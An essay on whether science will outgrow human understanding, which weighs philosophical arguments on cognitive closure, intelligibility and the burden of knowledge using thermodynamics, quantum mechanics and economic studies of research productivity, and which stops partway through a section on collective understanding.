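# Whether science becomes too complex for humans to understand, with thermodynamics and quantum physics as test cases

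## What "too complex to understand" can mean

Philosophers of science have two familiar answers to the question of whether science will become too complex for people to understand. Pessimists point out that a dog will never understand prime numbers, however much training it gets. The human brain is also an animal organ, which evolved for survival and reproduction, so they expect some truths about the universe to be beyond it. Optimists point to the history of science. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space, but schoolchildren now learn both. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes both positions and defends a version of the optimistic one.

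We can test these answers against thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, because both puzzled their first readers and are now undergraduate subjects. But their histories settle little while the claim is vague, because "science is becoming too complex to understand" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may have no bearing on another.

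### What can be complex

Isaac Newton's theory of gravity is a convenient example, since hardly anyone now thinks of it as beyond human understanding. The postulates of a theory are its basic statements, from which the rest follows, and the central postulate here fits on one line:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies grows with the product of their masses, m₁ and m₂, and falls with the square of the distance r between them; G is a measured constant. Newton's laws of motion, which link a force to the acceleration it produces, complete the theory, and a pupil can memorise all of it in an afternoon.

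The consequences of a theory, meaning what follows from its postulates for a particular system, can be far harder to work out than the postulates are to state. The law of gravity can be written in one line, and for two bodies its equations have an exact solution. A planet and its star trace ellipses around their common centre of mass, and a short calculation gives their positions on any date. For three bodies, the positions and velocities are eighteen numbers, and the conservation laws (for energy, momentum, angular momentum and the steady drift of the centre of mass) fix only ten combinations of them. There is no general closed-form solution, that is, no finite formula in standard functions that covers every starting arrangement. Astronomers instead have a computer move the bodies forward in small steps, recalculating the forces at each step. For many arrangements, a tiny error in the starting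 positions grows until the forecast is worthless.

Exposition is the way people write a theory down and teach it, and it can change while the content stays the same. Newton's *Principia* of 1687 relies largely on geometric proofs about lines and areas, which most physicists today would find slow to read. A modern textbook derives the same planetary orbits with calculus and vectors in a few pages.

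Those few pages are short only for a reader who already knows calculus, and learning calculus is a separate source of difficulty. Economists and others call the amount a newcomer must learn before contributing at the edge of a field the burden of knowledge. It can grow even while every single theory becomes easier to learn, because there are more theories. Since 1687, Newton's postulates about gravity have not changed, explanations of the theory have become easier to follow, its known consequences have multiplied, and an astronomer has more to learn before doing anything new. Whether the theory has become more complex therefore depends on which of these is meant.

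### Calculating, explaining and grasping

"Understand" is as vague a word as "complex". At a minimum, it may mean being able to get the right number. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the outcomes of all particle experiments, the products of all chemical reactions and the functions of all proteins. Scientists would be delighted to have it, but would still want to know how the predictions come about. Krenn and colleagues considered AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to be such an oracle. They expected it to transform biochemistry without directly giving anyone new understanding. Similarly, a student can get the right number from a formula with no idea why the formula works.

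Being able to explain something takes more than this, and more than naming its cause. De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?*, describe a student who, when asked why global warming happens, replies "because of the greenhouse effect". The reply is correct, but if the student can't say how the effect works or what would follow from it in a particular case, he knows the cause without understanding the warming. De Haro and de Regt conclude that understanding is a skill, the ability to apply what one knows, whereas other philosophers have treated it as simply more knowledge.

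Understanding can also mean intuitive grasp, the sense that one sees how a thing works. Physicists have disagreed over what supplies it. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin wanted a mechanical model of a subject before he would call it understood, while Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wanted theories that people can visualise. The feeling of grasp is a poor guide by itself, because scientists have often felt they understood something when their explanation was wrong, a point *Understanding Physics* (2021) credits to the philosopher J. D. Trout. A person can also fully understand a theory that is false. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) gives the example of a historian who understands Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre of the solar system.

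### De Regt's test of intelligibility

If feelings mislead, a test that an observer can apply from outside would help. The Dutch philosopher of science Henk de Regt proposed one in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation, a wording repeated in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026). Werner Heisenberg expressed a similar idea in 1927. According to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), he wrote that physicists believe they understand a theory when they can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that applying it never produces a contradiction.

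According to de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is free of contradiction. He requires the theory to be intelligible because scientists need a sense of where it leads in order to apply it. For example, the general equations of quantum mechanics do not by themselves describe a real hydrogen atom. A physicist has to build a model of the atom, deciding what to idealise and what to approximate, and De Haro and de Regt argue that no fixed set of rules can replace this judgement.

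Newtonian gravity easily meets de Regt's standard of intelligibility. Without calculating, a physicist can tell that an outer planet moves more slowly than an inner one, and that a light, distant third body will only slightly disturb the orbits of the other two. With three stars of similar mass close together, she can still foresee that the motion will be irregular and that in many cases one star will eventually escape, but not which star or when. Many of the theory's exact consequences are out of reach, but by this standard the three-body problem is no evidence that people fail to understand gravity. However, the standard concerns a theory's "characteristic" consequences, and it gives no rule for deciding which those are.

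The result also depends on who takes the test. In quantum mechanics, according to Boudry and colleagues, a beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully even to reach trivial results. An expert can often use rough estimates and analogies with other parts of physics to anticipate the sort of result a detailed calculation will give, and may sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why. De Regt's account allowed for this from the start. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that which theories count as intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. If that is right, we can't tell from a new theory's first reception whether it will stay unintelligible.

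In a harder case from astrophysics, the theory is familiar but a computer does the calculations. Price and other astrophysicists simulated a massive black hole tearing apart a star to find out why some signals from such events contain visible and ultraviolet light. In the simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the disrupted star, and its surface was at the right temperature to emit that light. De Regt and colleagues hold that astrophysicists understand such a signal when they can trace it back through a simulation whose characteristic consequences they grasp, some by picturing the process and others through a mathematical derivation. By this standard, a researcher who has only the simulation's output does not understand the signal.

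Critics have found de Regt's account too permissive in some respects and too strict in others. Reviewing *Understanding Scientific Understanding* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one critic objected that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, seems able to meet all of de Regt's conditions for understanding a phenomenon. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, examined how Christiaan Huygens received Newton's theory and judged the intelligibility criterion too strong, since scientists can follow each other's positions, in words and in numbers, while disagreeing about what a proper explanation is. De Regt offers the test only as a sufficient condition, and only for quantitative theories. Passing it is therefore good evidence of understanding, but failing it is much weaker evidence that a theory has become too complex for its users.

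De Regt and colleagues now propose applying the requirement to models and other representations as well as theories. In neuroscience, for instance, researchers work almost entirely with models and have hardly any fundamental theory. Such a science may never have a one-line law, so asking whether it is too complex to understand means asking about its models.

### Describing the world and having a feel for the description

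Boudry and colleagues draw a different distinction, between representational access and imaginative understanding. Representational access is the ability to form an accurate scientific description of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of that description, which requires more than being able to calculate with it.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Its properties are easy to derive. Moving a square at right angles to its plane produces a cube. The corners double from 4 to 8, and the edges double and gain one more for each corner of the square, giving 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. Moving the cube in a fourth direction likewise gives 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Mathematicians can also work out the tesseract's symmetries and its projections in three dimensions, but they probably cannot visualize one as anybody can visualize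 a cube. The curvature of space-time is similar. Satellite navigation in a phone relies on an accurate theory of it, but nobody imagines it as easily as an apple falling from a tree.

Vlerick and Boudry listed the possible combinations in their earlier paper. People may have a true theory and grasp it, lack access to the true theory and be unable to grasp it even if somebody gave it to them, grasp a false theory, or have a true theory that they cannot grasp. Vlerick and Boudry think pessimists tend to overlook this last possibility when they infer from a feeling of bafflement that the truth is out of reach.

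How much falls under that last heading depends on how strictly we define "grasp". The tesseract example suggests that grasping means picturing. For quantum mechanics, Boudry and colleagues accept a weaker standard, the expert's sense of what result to expect, which is close to de Regt's test. By that standard mathematicians do grasp the tesseract, since they can see at once that one more dimension will double the number of corners again. De Haro and de Regt explicitly defend the weaker standard, arguing that visualisation is one useful tool for understanding among others. If understanding requires a picture, parts of physics have been beyond human understanding for about a century, though research in them has continued.

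### Aids, limits and colleagues

Anyone who claims that the mind has limits also needs to specify whether they mean the unaided brain or the brain with its aids. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or X-rays with bare eyes, but film and detectors make both visible. Boudry and colleagues argue that aids extend thought in the same way. Writing adds to memory, and mathematics and computers let climate scientists model a system that no unaided brain could follow. A mind extension is any tool, notation, machine or group of colleagues that lets a person think what an unaided brain could not. Few people would dispute that unaided brains are inadequate for modern physics. The open question is whether brains with all their aids are adequate. Not every aid helps with every kind of understanding, though. A new notation may let a physicist see consequences that she previously had to calculate, while a faster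 computer may only give her more results to interpret.

Limits can also be hard or soft. A hard limit is a point past which no effort helps, which Boudry and colleagues compare to a wall. Some philosophers believe in a hard limit called cognitive closure, the supposed inability of a kind of mind to reach or grasp certain truths whatever its effort. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the obstacle must lie in the thinker, hold in principle, and be complete. Our inability to see beyond the edge of the visible universe does not qualify, because any observer in our position would share it, however clever. With a soft limit, each step takes more effort than the last but no particular step is impossible, as when someone wades into a swamp. Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory, expected something like this, with every advance making the next task harder and requiring a finer division of labour.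 A soft limit may still stop a field completely in practice if the next step needs more resources than any society will commit.

Because scientists divide their labour, a community may understand something that no single member fully does. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle whose detection took a very large accelerator and thousands of collaborators. Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community understands it collectively. That is reasonable if each part of the work has someone who can explain it and whom the others can question. But a community may keep this collective understanding even after it no longer has anyone who grasps the whole.

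Someone who says that science is becoming too complex to understand may therefore be making any of these claims:

- The postulates of future theories will be too intricate for anyone to learn.
- The exposition of new theories will stay as difficult as it was on first publication, however long teachers work on it.
- People will know the postulates and be unable to foresee or derive what follows from them in the cases that matter.
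- The training needed to reach the edge of a field will take up too much of a working life.
- Some parts of the world will never have an accurate description that humans can form, with any mind extension.
- Accurate theories will exist, and people will calculate with them, but nobody will have an intuitive grasp of them.
- Communities will go on understanding their subjects after no individual member can.

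Most of these claims have a hard version, that no amount of effort would let humans understand the science, and a soft version, that understanding it takes more and more effort.

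## The argument from the fixed limits of the human mind

The best-known argument for a hard limit on science starts from biology. Its conclusion is that some parts of the world will never have an accurate description that humans can form, whatever tools they use. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. The human mind depends on the brain, a finite organ that evolved.
2. The structure of any such organ limits what it can do.
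3. Nothing guarantees that all true theories lie within the limits of the human brain.
4. So some true theories probably lie outside them.

Even without a guarantee, every true theory might happen to be within human reach, so defenders of the argument need a reason to think otherwise. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose view Boudry and colleagues summarise, bases one on evolution. Natural selection tends to produce solutions that use few resources and are good enough for an animal's surroundings. If our ancestors could leave descendants without understanding the universe at large, there was no reason for them to evolve a brain that could understand it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher concluded instead that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. Brains use a lot of energy, and they would hardly have grown so large if they had not helped their owners make sense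 of things. But this supports confidence only about the things our ancestors dealt with, since misjudging the distance to a branch could injure them but false beliefs about electrons did them no harm.

### Fodor, Chomsky, McGinn and Rees

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most general version of the argument, which does not depend on evolution. According to Boudry and colleagues, he held that any finite cognitive system has an "endogenous structure", a built-in organisation that restricts the kinds of representation it can process. Humans are such systems, so there must be thoughts they are not equipped to think. The same would be true of any alien or machine, and Fodor called the idea of a mind without such bounds incoherent.

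In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) also suggested that people may never understand general mental processes, such as thought and the forming of beliefs. Cognitive science had made almost no progress on them, and he suspected that researchers had a serious hope of understanding only specialised mental systems, each of which deals with one kind of material.

One objection to Fodor is that people also acquire concepts by relying on experts and instruments. Most people who use the word "electron" could not detect one, but they can talk and reason about electrons because physicists can detect them. If the objection is right, the mind's built-in structure does not determine which concepts a person can have, though someone who acquires a concept this way may have little grasp of it.

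The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and without such constraints an organism would be a shapeless thing, moulded by the accidents of its environment. Chomsky expects that whatever makes some things easy for the mind to learn likewise puts others out of reach. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept.

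According to Chomsky, what counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that no unaided human can match, although he notes that people can sometimes do the same with sophisticated instruments. If instruments can remove a limit, it applies only to what the brain can do without them.

Colin McGinn, the philosopher who coined the term "cognitive closure", went further and named the mysteries. Vlerick and Boudry report that he thinks human minds are closed to the answer to the mind-body problem, the question of how a brain gives rise to consciousness. His list also includes the self, meaning, free will and the nature of knowledge. He thinks our minds happen to be the wrong kind for finding these answers. He sees nothing supernatural in the subjects, and he does not think their answers are harder in themselves than those to ordinary scientific questions.

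McGinn also has a conjecture about why the human mind cannot explain consciousness. He proposes that people understand a thing by breaking it down into basic elements and finding the laws by which they combine, a method he calls "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. The method works for the pressure of a gas, which follows from the motion of its molecules. McGinn thinks it fails for consciousness because conscious states are not built out of parts of the brain in this way. In his view, philosophers who face the problem reduce consciousness to something familiar, declare it a basic fact, appeal to the supernatural or deny that it exists, and none of these responses solves it.

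McGinn's conjecture that people can think only in terms of elements and their combinations makes his position easier to test than Fodor's or Chomsky's, since psychologists can investigate how people combine ideas. Boudry and colleagues consider the conjecture speculative and only loosely connected to current cognitive science. Physics also provides some evidence against it. When two particles are entangled, even a complete description of each one separately does not determine the state of the pair, yet physicists have a very accurate theory of such pairs. If the conjecture is true, the restriction must be looser than it first sounds.

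In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay that Confluence republished from Aeon, the astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests that some concepts essential to a full understanding of reality may be as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. He thinks the many-dimensional geometry of string theory, a proposed fundamental theory of physics, may be too hard for anyone. We may fail sooner to understand very complex systems, such as our own brains. Rees points out that this kind of complexity has little to do with size or strangeness, since simple equations describe a black hole exactly, while an animal has structure on every scale from its proteins to its limbs.

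People might fail to understand string theory and the brain for different reasons. With string theory, they might be unable to learn the postulates. The brain, as far as anyone knows, obeys postulates that physicists already have, so the difficulty would lie in working out the consequences. Rees calls his view a hunch and gives no argument that either obstacle is permanent.

In a 2019 article for The Conversation, Boudry reports an objection by the philosopher Daniel Dennett to these comparisons with animals. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it cannot understand the question either. People can ask questions, reflect on them and replace them with better ones. Boudry doubts that there is any class of questions that humans can fully understand but never answer. This has some force against McGinn, whose questions at least seem comprehensible, but less against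 Rees, who is thinking of concepts that nobody has had. Boudry replies that we can say nothing about questions we cannot frame, not even that they will remain unanswered. Rees's suggestion therefore remains possible, but there is no evidence for it.

### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the comparison with apes is wrong. His argument, from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), relies on a result from the theory of computation. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reproduces the central passage. A small set of basic operations, combined and repeated, is enough for any computation. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can carry out any sequence of these operations it is given. With enough time and memory, a universal machine can compute anything that any other computer can. A laptop is universal in this sense, and so is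 a patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper, but a simple adding machine is not. In *The Deutsch Files II*, a 2024 interview with Naval, Deutsch said that aliens might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but not ones that could compute something ours cannot, unless current physics is mistaken.

Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. If another intelligence understands things that we don't, and its only advantages are speed and memory, he says people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it has some other kind of advantage, which no amount of automation could supply, he thinks part of the world would be inexplicable, and that believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the supernatural.

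This objection attacks the premise that an organ's structure limits what it can do. A universal computer has a definite structure, as Chomsky says any capable thing must, but it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If the mind resembles such a machine, its limits are also time and memory. The brain is finite, so some theories might still be too long for anybody to learn, but no theory would be beyond people's understanding because of the kind of mind they have.

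A soft limit can still be severe. A person who performed one step of a calculation every second for eighty years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which an ordinary processor can do in roughly a second. Computers remove this obstacle to calculating, but they remove the obstacle to understanding only if their output is short enough for a person to take in. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a limit on memory also limits the concepts and theories a person can entertain, so a limit of quantity becomes a limit of kind. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is true of storage, but the reader of a long theory still has to connect its parts in her own head.

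Deutsch answers this argument in an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*. No one could memorise all the observations of the planets, but many astronomers understand how the planets move because one comparatively simple theory covers all the observations. On this view, memory is a barrier only where no such theory exists, and Deutsch expects theories to become deeper and fewer over time.

Chomsky replies to Deutsch that infinite progress is not the same as limitless progress. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and there are infinitely many whole numbers, but they don't include all the real numbers. He is right that science could advance for ever and still never reach certain truths. But universality is a stronger claim than infinity, since a universal computer can run every possible program. Even a universal computer can't produce the digits of most real numbers,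 because there are more real numbers than possible programs. But this limit would apply equally to any alien, so it is not cognitive closure, which has to come from the particular thinker.

Rees replies differently: he argues that computing something is not the same as comprehending it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, a pattern that comes from a very short rule. The rule starts from 0 and repeatedly squares the current value and adds a fixed complex number c, which can be any point on a plane. With c = 1 the values are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and grow without limit. With c = −1 they alternate between 0 and −1. The set consists of every c for which the values stay within bounds. A modest computer can plot the set, whose edge shows intricate detail at every magnification. Rees says that nobody who had only the rule could visualise this pattern as they can visualise a circle.

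The example is weaker than the distinction it illustrates, because visualising is only one form of understanding. A mathematician can tell from the rule, without plotting anything, that the top half of the pattern mirrors the bottom half. But Rees is right that computing and comprehending differ, and Deutsch agrees with him. Deutsch told Naval about an arrangement of dominoes whose collisions carry out a calculation about prime numbers. Someone could follow every collision and correctly predict that a certain domino will never fall, without knowing that the reason has to do with prime numbers. So being able to carry out any computation does not guarantee being able to understand any explanation. Deutsch also needs the premise that we can understand any explanation that other minds could.

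Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural does not establish this premise. If another species could understand how brains produce consciousness, consciousness would have a natural explanation that people lack, which is what McGinn believes. Deutsch might answer that a human with a computer could simulate the other species' thinking one step at a time. But a commenter on the forum post argues that the person running the simulation need not understand what the simulated mind understands. He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who does not know Chinese gives sensible answers in it by following instructions for handling its symbols.

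Fodor raised a related doubt in 1983, while writing about how minds develop. Logicians can construct arbitrarily complicated processes from elementary ones, but it does not follow that any learner could acquire those processes from experience. Deutsch's argument makes a limit in the mind's basic repertoire unlikely, but it doesn't show that people can reach every explanation from what they know now.

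### Hard to imagine and impossible to describe

Boudry and colleagues defend a more modest position than Deutsch. They allow that some areas of reality may never be fully described, but argue that nobody has given a good reason to expect a hard limit in any particular place. They first criticize McGinn's evidence for cognitive closure. McGinn claims that the correct theory of mind and brain is inaccessible to humans, which is a claim about representational access. In support, he writes that the link between them is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" and that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". These remarks describe a failure of imaginative understanding, and he gives no argument that what is hard to imagine must be impossible for any human to describe.

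In the article for The Conversation, Boudry illustrates the gap between having an answer and understanding it with a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. An alien civilisation builds a vast computer to find the answer to life, the universe and everything. The computer answers "42", and nobody knows what that means. Vlerick and Boudry point out that McGinn himself accepts that people have access to the very counterintuitive theories of modern physics, so he can't treat bafflement as proof of closure in general. They add that intuition may have framed the mind-body problem badly. Someone who asks how an immortal soul enters the body will never find a scientific answer, because the question assumes something false. Vlerick and Boudry claim only to remove McGinn's argument for closure, and accept that the human mind might still be closed to the answer.

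Boudry and colleagues make a similar criticism of Chomsky. They say he overlooks the possibility that science could progress beyond human comprehension. This criticism is less fair, because Chomsky argues in his 2014 lecture that physics has done just that since Newton. He also allows that there could be an intelligible theory of free human action even if the action itself remained incomprehensible to us.

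Boudry and colleagues also argue that people can combine mind extensions and use them to make new ones. They compare animal minds to adding machines, which have rigid limits, and human minds with their tools to universal computers. To show that a problem will always be a mystery, someone would therefore have to show that no possible combination of extensions, including those not yet invented, could bring people closer to a solution. To show this for consciousness, McGinn would need to know more about consciousness, the human mind and why the two do not match than his own theory says people can know.

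This puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, which is reasonable if the pessimist claims certainty. It is less effective against someone who says only that some truths are probably out of reach. Chomsky's point about infinity also applies, since people might combine tools without end and never reach some ideas. Tools must also deliver their results in a form people can use. Film makes X-rays visible, but there may not be an equivalent for every concept.

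The third part is a thought experiment in which alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago, when humans have no writing or mathematics, and report on the prospects of the species. They find that human eyes respond only to wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres, and that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds and in weak gravity. They conclude that humans will never conceive of curved spacetime. Humans later did, although the aliens' evidence was accurate and human biology has hardly changed since.

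The example seriously weakens Pinker's reasoning because it shows that people can understand things their ancestors never needed to, which makes the ancestral environment a poor guide to the mind's limits. But only successes can serve as examples of this kind. If there are truths that humans will never reach, nobody can list them alongside spacetime curvature and count how often pessimistic forecasts come true.

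### Quantum mechanics as a case study

Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics as their main example of a theory that describes the world accurately but defies intuition. General relativity is also strange, but they consider it closer to everyday thinking because physicists can still list an object's properties in the classical way. Quantum mechanics instead describes the state of a system with complex numbers called amplitudes. The squared size of each amplitude gives the probability of a possible result.

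A simple case shows the difference between amplitudes and probabilities. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of size 1/2. If only one route is open, the probability of arrival is (1/2)² = 1/4. If both are open, a physicist adds the amplitudes before squaring. When they have the same sign, the probability is (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1. When they have opposite signs, it is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0, so opening a second route can stop the particle from arriving at all. Ordinary chances never behave like this; opening a second door into a room does not prevent people from getting in. Physicists can still do the calculations, and experiments confirm the results with great accuracy.

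There is also no single picture behind the calculations. Physicists can get identical predictions by replacing amplitudes with Wigner functions, which assign ordinary real numbers to combinations of position and momentum. Wigner functions resemble probability distributions, except that they can be negative. Boudry and colleagues say that physicists do not even try to agree on the true picture of a quantum state, and treat the alternatives as mathematical tools for making predictions.

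The case for optimism about intuition rests on metaphors. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, with electrons in place of planets. Students still meet this model, learn why it fails, and go on to a better one. Metaphors can also build on each other, so a theory that one generation found strange can help a later generation understand a new one. The solar system was itself once hard to accept, and Newton made orbits easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired horizontally from a high mountain.

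Some of these comparisons do more than provide a picture. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, which sounds like a peculiarity of the atomic world. Boudry and colleagues trace it to a property of all waves. A wave that occupies only a short stretch of space has to combine many wavelengths. If Δx is the spread of the wave in space and Δk the spread in its wavenumber, a measure of how closely the crests follow each other, then

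Δx · Δk ≥ 1/2

In quantum mechanics a particle's momentum is p = ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying both sides by ħ gives the uncertainty principle:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

A student who knows about sound or water waves already has most of what she needs to see why the uncertainty principle holds. She still has to learn the link between momentum and waves, which has no everyday counterpart. Wave metaphors also have limits, because quantum states belong to mathematical spaces that can have infinitely many dimensions and odd properties that three-dimensional experience does not prepare anyone for. Boudry and colleagues accept that even experienced teachers of quantum physics may never have a complete intuitive understanding of it, and claim only that people can keep improving.

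### Familiarity and understanding

Boudry and colleagues expect people to get used to today's strange theories, as they did to a moving Earth and to solid objects that are mostly empty. Chomsky reads the history differently. For Galileo and his successors, understanding something in nature meant seeing how a skilled craftsman could in principle build it from parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity, however, acts across empty space with nothing pushing. Newton himself called this an absurdity, and the philosopher John Locke found it inconceivable. Later physicists stopped worrying about it, and Chomsky quotes the nineteenth-century historian Friedrich Lange's observation that people had simply grown accustomed to the notion of such forces. According to Chomsky, scientists had lowered their aim from understanding the world itself to understanding theories about it.

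Both readings fit the fact that pupils now find Newton's law easy. The theory easily passes de Regt's test. But for two centuries nobody could say how one body acts on another at a distance, which was what Newton's contemporaries wanted to know. General relativity eventually gave an answer: matter curves the spacetime around it, and changes in the curvature spread at a finite speed. So the question was not a permanent mystery, but physicists answered it with a better description that is harder to picture than Newton's law.

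Boudry and colleagues acknowledge that in the future perhaps only a few people, "and eventually no-one at all", will be able to understand some scientific theories. They regard this as a soft limit, which is compatible with everything else they say. But they also concede much of what matters to a reader who fears that science will become too complex to understand. Such a reader may not be comforted to hear that the theories will be accurate.

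Vlerick and Boudry do not think a loss of grasp would much affect the prospects of science, because a theory can be true even if it makes sense to nobody. But in a later paper, Boudry and colleagues call experts' intuitions vital for physics beyond the fully solvable textbook examples. If they are right, losing grasp would in practice also limit access. Scientists who no longer had a feel for their theories could still use them for routine calculations, but would find it harder to apply them to new cases or find their replacements.

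## The argument from the growing amount to be learned

Science could become too much for people to learn even if no truth is beyond human understanding. Researchers have to learn part of what their predecessors found before they can add to it, and their working lives are limited. If this learning takes longer in each generation, less time is left for discovery, and training could eventually take up a whole career. This would be a soft limit of the kind Planck expected.

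A simple formula shows how people might respond. Suppose a field contains an amount of knowledge K, and a newcomer learns a share s of it at a rate r. Her training time T is then

T = s · K / r

If the field contains 40 units of material and she learns 4 units a year, mastering all of it takes 10 years. If the field then doubles to 80 units, she can train for 20 years, or she can learn half of it in 10 years and work with a colleague who knows the other half. Alternatively, her teachers can improve their explanations until she learns 8 units a year, or a new theory can make enough of the old material unnecessary that the field shrinks back to 40 units. Pessimists expect longer training and narrower specialization, while optimists expect better teaching and simpler theories.

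The units are imaginary, since nobody can count knowledge this way. The formula also assumes that a field divides neatly, and that two people who each know half of it can do anything that one person who knows all of it could.

### Wigner on the future of science

The physicist Eugene Wigner, who won a Nobel Prize in 1963, wondered in *The limits of science* (1950) whether science would one day perish, as everything that comes into existence deserves to, according to a line in Goethe's *Faust*. He compared this to speculating about the fate of somebody very dear. He assumed the best conditions for science and set aside accidents, although the danger of them was real. A war, for example, could stop research even if science had no limits of its own.

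Wigner described two obstacles in a later essay, *The Problems, Future and Limits of Science* (1995), which goes back to a conference in the 1970s. He called one of them emotional. Society may lose interest in science and stop supporting it, and young people may come to dislike the idea of devoting their lives to it. The other is cognitive, since human intelligence is finite and may not be able to cope with the problems that science will present. The physicist Marcelo Alonso, who knew Wigner, reports in *EUGENE P. WIGNER (1902-1995)* that Wigner also considered economics, ethics and nature itself as possible limits on the growth of knowledge.

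Long training could connect the two obstacles. A student who expects to start contributing at 40 may be less willing to enter a field than an equally able student who expects to start at 25, so some people who could have handled the problems might never try.

*Science Quotes by Eugene Paul Wigner*, an online collection, credits him with a blunter version of the argument, without giving a date or source. The remark is that training a physicist to understand the problems of physics now takes so long that he is already too old to solve them. This assumes that people get worse at solving problems as they age, but the argument holds without that assumption. A physicist who stayed equally inventive until retirement would still lose a productive year for every extra year of study.

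Wigner's own career fits the argument poorly. Alonso reports that Wigner trained as a chemical engineer and never had a formal university education in physics. At 22 he was publishing on how colliding atoms form molecules, and at 28 he published a book that applied group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to the spectra of atoms. He was exceptionally gifted, but he was also lucky, because the old theory of the atom was failing and its replacement was new to everyone. The training a physicist needs depends on how much of the older material today's problems require, and that amount can fall suddenly.

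### What economists have measured

One career can't show whether the burden of knowledge is growing on average. The economist Benjamin Jones looked for signs of it in a 2009 paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. He reasoned that if knowledge accumulates (K grows in the formula), later generations of inventors can respond by studying for longer (T rises) or by learning a narrower field (s falls), and that narrower inventors will need more collaborators. Using records of individual inventors, he found that over time inventors started later, specialised more and worked more in teams.

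These trends could have other causes. Employers may demand more qualifications than the work requires, and cheap travel and communication make it easier to collaborate. A second prediction in the same paper is therefore more informative. Jones expected inventors in fields with more to learn to cope by narrowing their expertise. They would be more specialised and work in larger teams than other inventors of the same period, but would not have studied for longer. His data showed this pattern. A general rise in qualifications would not produce it, although expensive equipment might also lead to larger teams in those fields.

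*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, measures research effort instead of training. It defines research productivity as a rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers who produce it. In their best-known case, doubling the density of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they compare research effort with the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. There too, effort rose much faster than the results.

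These figures treat every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether from a thousand components to two thousand or from a billion to two billion. If we counted the components added per researcher instead, productivity would have risen enormously. Economists have good reason to prefer percentages, because steady economic growth requires steady percentage improvements, but it is less clear that a percentage is the right unit for scientific understanding.

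The falling ratio also has several possible explanations. Researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first, leaving ones that are harder for anybody, however well trained. Universities and funding bodies may waste more effort than they used to. Or newcomers may have more to learn. The ratio alone can't separate these causes, and probably all of them contribute.

Citations provide a third kind of evidence. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023) measures whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's predecessors. If later work cites the paper alone, the paper has in a sense replaced what came before. By this measure, newer papers and patents are less likely to break with the past. That would make sense if researchers had to master more old work and could only extend it slightly. But the measure would also decline if authors simply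 became more thorough about citing older papers.

None of these studies measures how hard a theory is to understand. Ten specialists may work together because each of their theories is difficult, or because their project uses ten fairly easy ones. Engineers who design chips today rely on the same postulates of quantum mechanics as engineers did in the 1970s, but people in the industry must between them know about more consequences, materials and manufacturing methods. To find out whether a theory has become harder or easier to learn, we would need something like the number of hours comparable students took to learn the same physics to the same standard from textbooks of different decades.

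### Results that no single person holds

Larger teams also make it more likely that a community will understand a discovery only collectively. Nielsen (2008), in *Science beyond individual understanding*, argues that such discoveries are a recent development. In the 1920s the astronomer Edwin Hubble discovered that the universe is expanding. He needed an advanced telescope, equipment for splitting starlight into its colours, and some of Einstein's physics. A dedicated person could learn all of this with years of study, so Hubble could understand his whole discovery.

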